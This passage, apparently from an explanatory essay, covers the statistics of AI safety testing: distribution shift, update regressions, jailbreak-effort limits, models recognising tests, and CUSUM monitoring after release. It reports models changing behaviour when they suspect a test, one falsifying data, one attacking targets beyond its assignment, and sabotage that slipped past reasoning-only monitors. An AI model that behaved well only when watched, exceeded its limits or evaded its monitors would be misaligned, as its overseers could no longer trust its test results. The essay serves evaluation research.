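θ in use ≤ G × θ in the tests

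The two limits suit different changes. In this example, the tests again support a limit of 1 in a million, and everything else about the driving stays the same:

| Change | D | G | Limit from D | Limit from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night driving rises from 10% to 20% of use | 0.1 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Snow, absent from the tests, makes up 0.1% of use | 0.001 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | None |

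An assessor can also combine them by setting aside the small share of use where the ratio is very high. If both changes happen, θ in use is at most 2 in a million plus the 0.1% for snow.

D and G are both hard to measure for images or text. Two sets of a million photographs will probably have no image in common, even if the same camera took them in the same week. Counting how often each image occurs would then give a D of 1. Sorting the images into kinds, such as day and night, makes counting possible but hides any differences within a kind, so the result can be far below the true D.

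A developer can also train a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones. If its accuracy is a on equal numbers of each, D is at least 2a − 1, so 55% accuracy means D is at least 0.1. But the limit on θ needs an upper bound on D, and a classifier that finds no difference does not show that D is small.

G is even harder to estimate, because a single input can determine it. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of 10 million test prompts, then becomes popular and appears in 1 of 1,000 real prompts. G is then at least 10,000, and the developer would need tens of millions of test prompts just to measure the phrase's original frequency.

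Even very realistic tests can have a large D. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coding assistant, with another language model playing the user and generating the computer's responses. The tasks were based on real use of such an assistant at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers then showed language models pairs of records, one simulated and one real, and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, but the best was right 62% of the time.

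The best possible accuracy on such pairs is ½ + D − D²/2, so an accuracy of 62% means D is at least 0.13. The limit on θ in use would then be no lower than 13%, however well the model did in the tests. Part of the difference may be stylistic, because one model produced all the real records and each judge produced the simulated records it saw.

### Software updates

Test evidence belongs to the version that produced it. To reuse it, the developer has to limit how much the update changed. Let δ be the probability that the new version fails in a scenario that the old version would have passed. Then

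θ of the new version ≤ θ of the old version + δ

Recorded drives can help to estimate δ. Suppose the old version of a driverless car completed 30,000 random scenarios without a failure, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate. The developer feeds the recorded sensor data to the new version, which gives the same commands throughout in 29,700 of the scenarios. It would have driven the same way in those scenarios, so the passes still count and don't need to be graded again.

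In the other 300 scenarios, the recording is valid only until the commands differ. If the developer treated all 300 as possible failures, the limit on δ would be about 1.1%, which is too high to be useful. If the developer re-runs them and all pass, the new version has its own record of 30,000 passes and the limit of 1 in 10,000 holds again. Any simulation gap then affects only the 1% of scenarios that were re-run.

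This works only if the developer did not use the 30,000 scenarios to design or train the update, since a version adjusted to pass them may do worse on others. It also works poorly for language models, because retraining changes the wording of nearly every answer and somebody has to grade the new ones.

Regression tests repeat cases that an earlier version failed. They can show that an old fault has not returned, but they do not show how many new faults there might be. They also exaggerate improvement. Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. On a test set made up of the old version's failures, the old version fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, although neither is safer.

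OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this kind for a model released in September 2026. The prompts came from attacking programs instructed to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected the earlier models to do worse. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that had played no part in the new model's training, to check that the model had not just learned to resist familiar attacks.

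OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new ending. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction in flagged endings from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%.

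Although the total number of flags fell, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. The monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, so the total may have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

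### Opponents who look for failures

Suppose a safeguard classifier for a language model misses a harmful request only when the request contains a phrase that appears in 1 of 10 million ordinary prompts. Its average failure rate is very low, and a random test will probably not include the phrase. An attacker who finds the phrase can use it in every request, which makes it 10 million times as frequent as in the test. The limit from G then exceeds 100%, so the average failure rate in ordinary use puts no useful limit on the failure rate against this attacker.

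A developer can still report how much effort people spent trying to break the system without success. Tests of safeguard classifiers often look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of such attempts on Anthropic's classifiers, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attack produced answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

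If successes arrive at a constant rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/1,700 per hour, or about one success per 570 hours of similar effort. In a public service where 10,000 people each tried for an hour, that limit would still allow about 18 successes.

The success criterion also matters, because an attack that got answers to seven of the eight questions would not count as universal but could still do harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore also compares systems by how often testers found any weakness and how quickly they found the first.

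A test record without failures may prove little. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) reported no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme, which invited people to break classifiers of that generation, did find one. This finding is consistent with the limit from 3,000 hours, which allows up to one success per 1,000 hours, but not with a claim that no universal jailbreak existed.

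How much testers can achieve in an hour also depends on how well the developer has safeguarded the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the expert time they needed for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025), who works at the institute, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. It reports that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and attributes the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

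These results support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, for example that a skilled team with ordinary access needs about seven hours. That may deter a casual user but not a determined group. The time needed can also fall quickly if attackers share methods or automate the search.

For automated attacks, the number of attempts is a better measure than hours. OpenAI reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

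Those figures do not show how often attacks would succeed with more attempts. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, the success rate would rise from 8.5% after 15 attempts to about 45% after 100. If 8.5% of scenarios were easy to attack and the rest impossible, the rate would stay at 8.5%. The attacks also dated from April 2026 or earlier, so presumably nobody had adapted them to Astra.

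### Systems that recognise a test

A car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road, but a language model may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave differently as a result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly identified a test in its written reasoning and decided against misbehaving.

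In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of safety tests in which the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 mentioned safety testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training. This part aimed to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not begun to mention safety tests everywhere.

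Later models often show higher rates of recognising tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 recognised a safety test in 14% of samples and reasoned about how somebody would grade it in 48%. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. The tests differ between reports, so only the Astra and GPT-5.5 figures are directly comparable.

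Some newer models mention the possibility of a test less often than earlier ones, and others mention it more often. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated research tasks, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports a significantly higher rate than in prior models.

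These figures count only what a model writes down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) says that Mythos 5 sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing the reasoning down.

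#### How well models can tell

Researchers can also ask a model directly how test-like a record looks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often each model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The rates ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. By the formula for pairs, 89% implies a D of at least 0.53 between these tests and this sample of real use.

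The measurement has weaknesses. Li and colleagues took the real records from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. The identity of the model that wrote a real record explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, so the judges were partly responding to style. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, and a model could hide what it recognises.

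Making tests more realistic only partly stops models from recognising them. Souly and colleagues distinguish between recognising a test from its surroundings, such as an implausible response from a simulated computer, and recognising it from the task itself. Their improved simulation reduced recognition from surroundings, but models could still tell tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research from ordinary coding work. If people gave a model the same tasks in real use, it might suspect a test there too, and its behaviour in tests would then remain a fair guide to its behaviour in use. Recognition is the greatest problem for dangerous tasks that rarely occur outside tests.

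#### The assumption that breaks

All the earlier limits assume that f(x), which records whether the system fails in scenario x, is the same in tests and in use. Suppose a model recognises some tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the unrecognised tests then provide evidence about real use. With 30,000 tests and no failures, the rule of three gives:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | 95% limit on θ in use |
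|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 41% | 17,700 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If models' written output showed every test they recognised, a share of 41% would weaken the limit by less than half. But the true share is unknown, and the limit becomes useless as that share approaches 100%. The table also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use, but they may be the milder tests, because dangerous requests are more likely to look like tests.

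An assessor could instead count the signs of a test as part of the input, which turns the problem into distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in tests and those in use. In the worst case, every failure falls exactly where the two differ. That would be a strange coincidence for a car, but it is realistic for a system that responds to signs of a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that recognition influenced how often o3 misbehaved. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of being tested, some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic noted that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse in general. In GPT-5, test recognition and deception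 were negatively correlated overall, but Apollo traced this to differences between the test scenarios.

Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, so it might not attack real targets this way. However, OpenAI notes that in past incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their assignments.

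Apollo concludes that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but part of it might be because Astra recognised that it was being tested.

### Monitoring after release

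Data from real use avoid several of these problems because they come from the right distribution and the current version of the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating audits after release as a continuing statistical test of whether a system still meets its safety limits.

A simple sequential test can watch for a doubled failure rate. Suppose a system has been failing in 1 of 10,000 scenarios and handles 10,000 a day, so the operator expects one failure a day. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1:

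- A failure doubles the score, because it is twice as likely at the doubled rate.
- A pass multiplies it by 0.9998/0.9999, so a day without failures reduces it by about 63%.
- If the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1.
- If it reaches 250, the monitor raises an alarm.

Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test because it is usually written as a sum of logarithms. The rule resembles the auditor's bets, which stay valid whenever the auditor stops, except that it resets. The reset keeps old successes from hiding a new problem, but it causes occasional false alarms, about one every 1,000 days when the failure rate is steady.

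If the rate doubles while the score is at 1, the alarm comes after about 12 days on average. By then the system has failed about 25 times, instead of the 12 or so expected at the old rate. For rarer failures, the number before the alarm stays the same but the delay grows. Here are the delays for the same test at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week, using its past crash rates:

| Event counted | Expected at the old rate | Average delay after the rate doubles |
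|---|---|---|
| Failure in the example | 1 a day | 12 days |
| Waymo crash with an inflated airbag | 1.9 a week | 6 weeks |
| Waymo crash with a serious injury | 1 every 23 weeks | More than 5 years |

Lowering the alarm level gives an operator faster warnings but more false alarms. The operator can also monitor more frequent events, such as crashes that deploy an airbag, if they tend to rise and fall with the serious ones. Much larger increases in the failure rate show up sooner because failures occur more often.

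The calculation assumes somebody recognises each failure promptly. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the correct judgement may arrive late or never. If the operator catches only half of all failures, the delay doubles. If an update makes failures harder to see, the number of recognised failures may fall while the true failure rate rises.

Missing records cause a similar problem. Ghosh and André (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, fill gaps in a log by simulating many paths the system could have taken between the recorded points. With their settings, about 1,145 random paths without a violation support the claim that at least 99% of the paths consistent with the log are safe. The claim depends on the simulation and covers only the period in the log.

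Monitoring also doesn't fully solve the problem of recognition. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model might behave well only when it believes somebody is watching. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of software tools internally and for customers. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage their systems, monitors that read only Astra's reasoning missed some of the sabotage. A specialised monitor that also checked its actions missed almost none, but the monitoring system in regular use sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.
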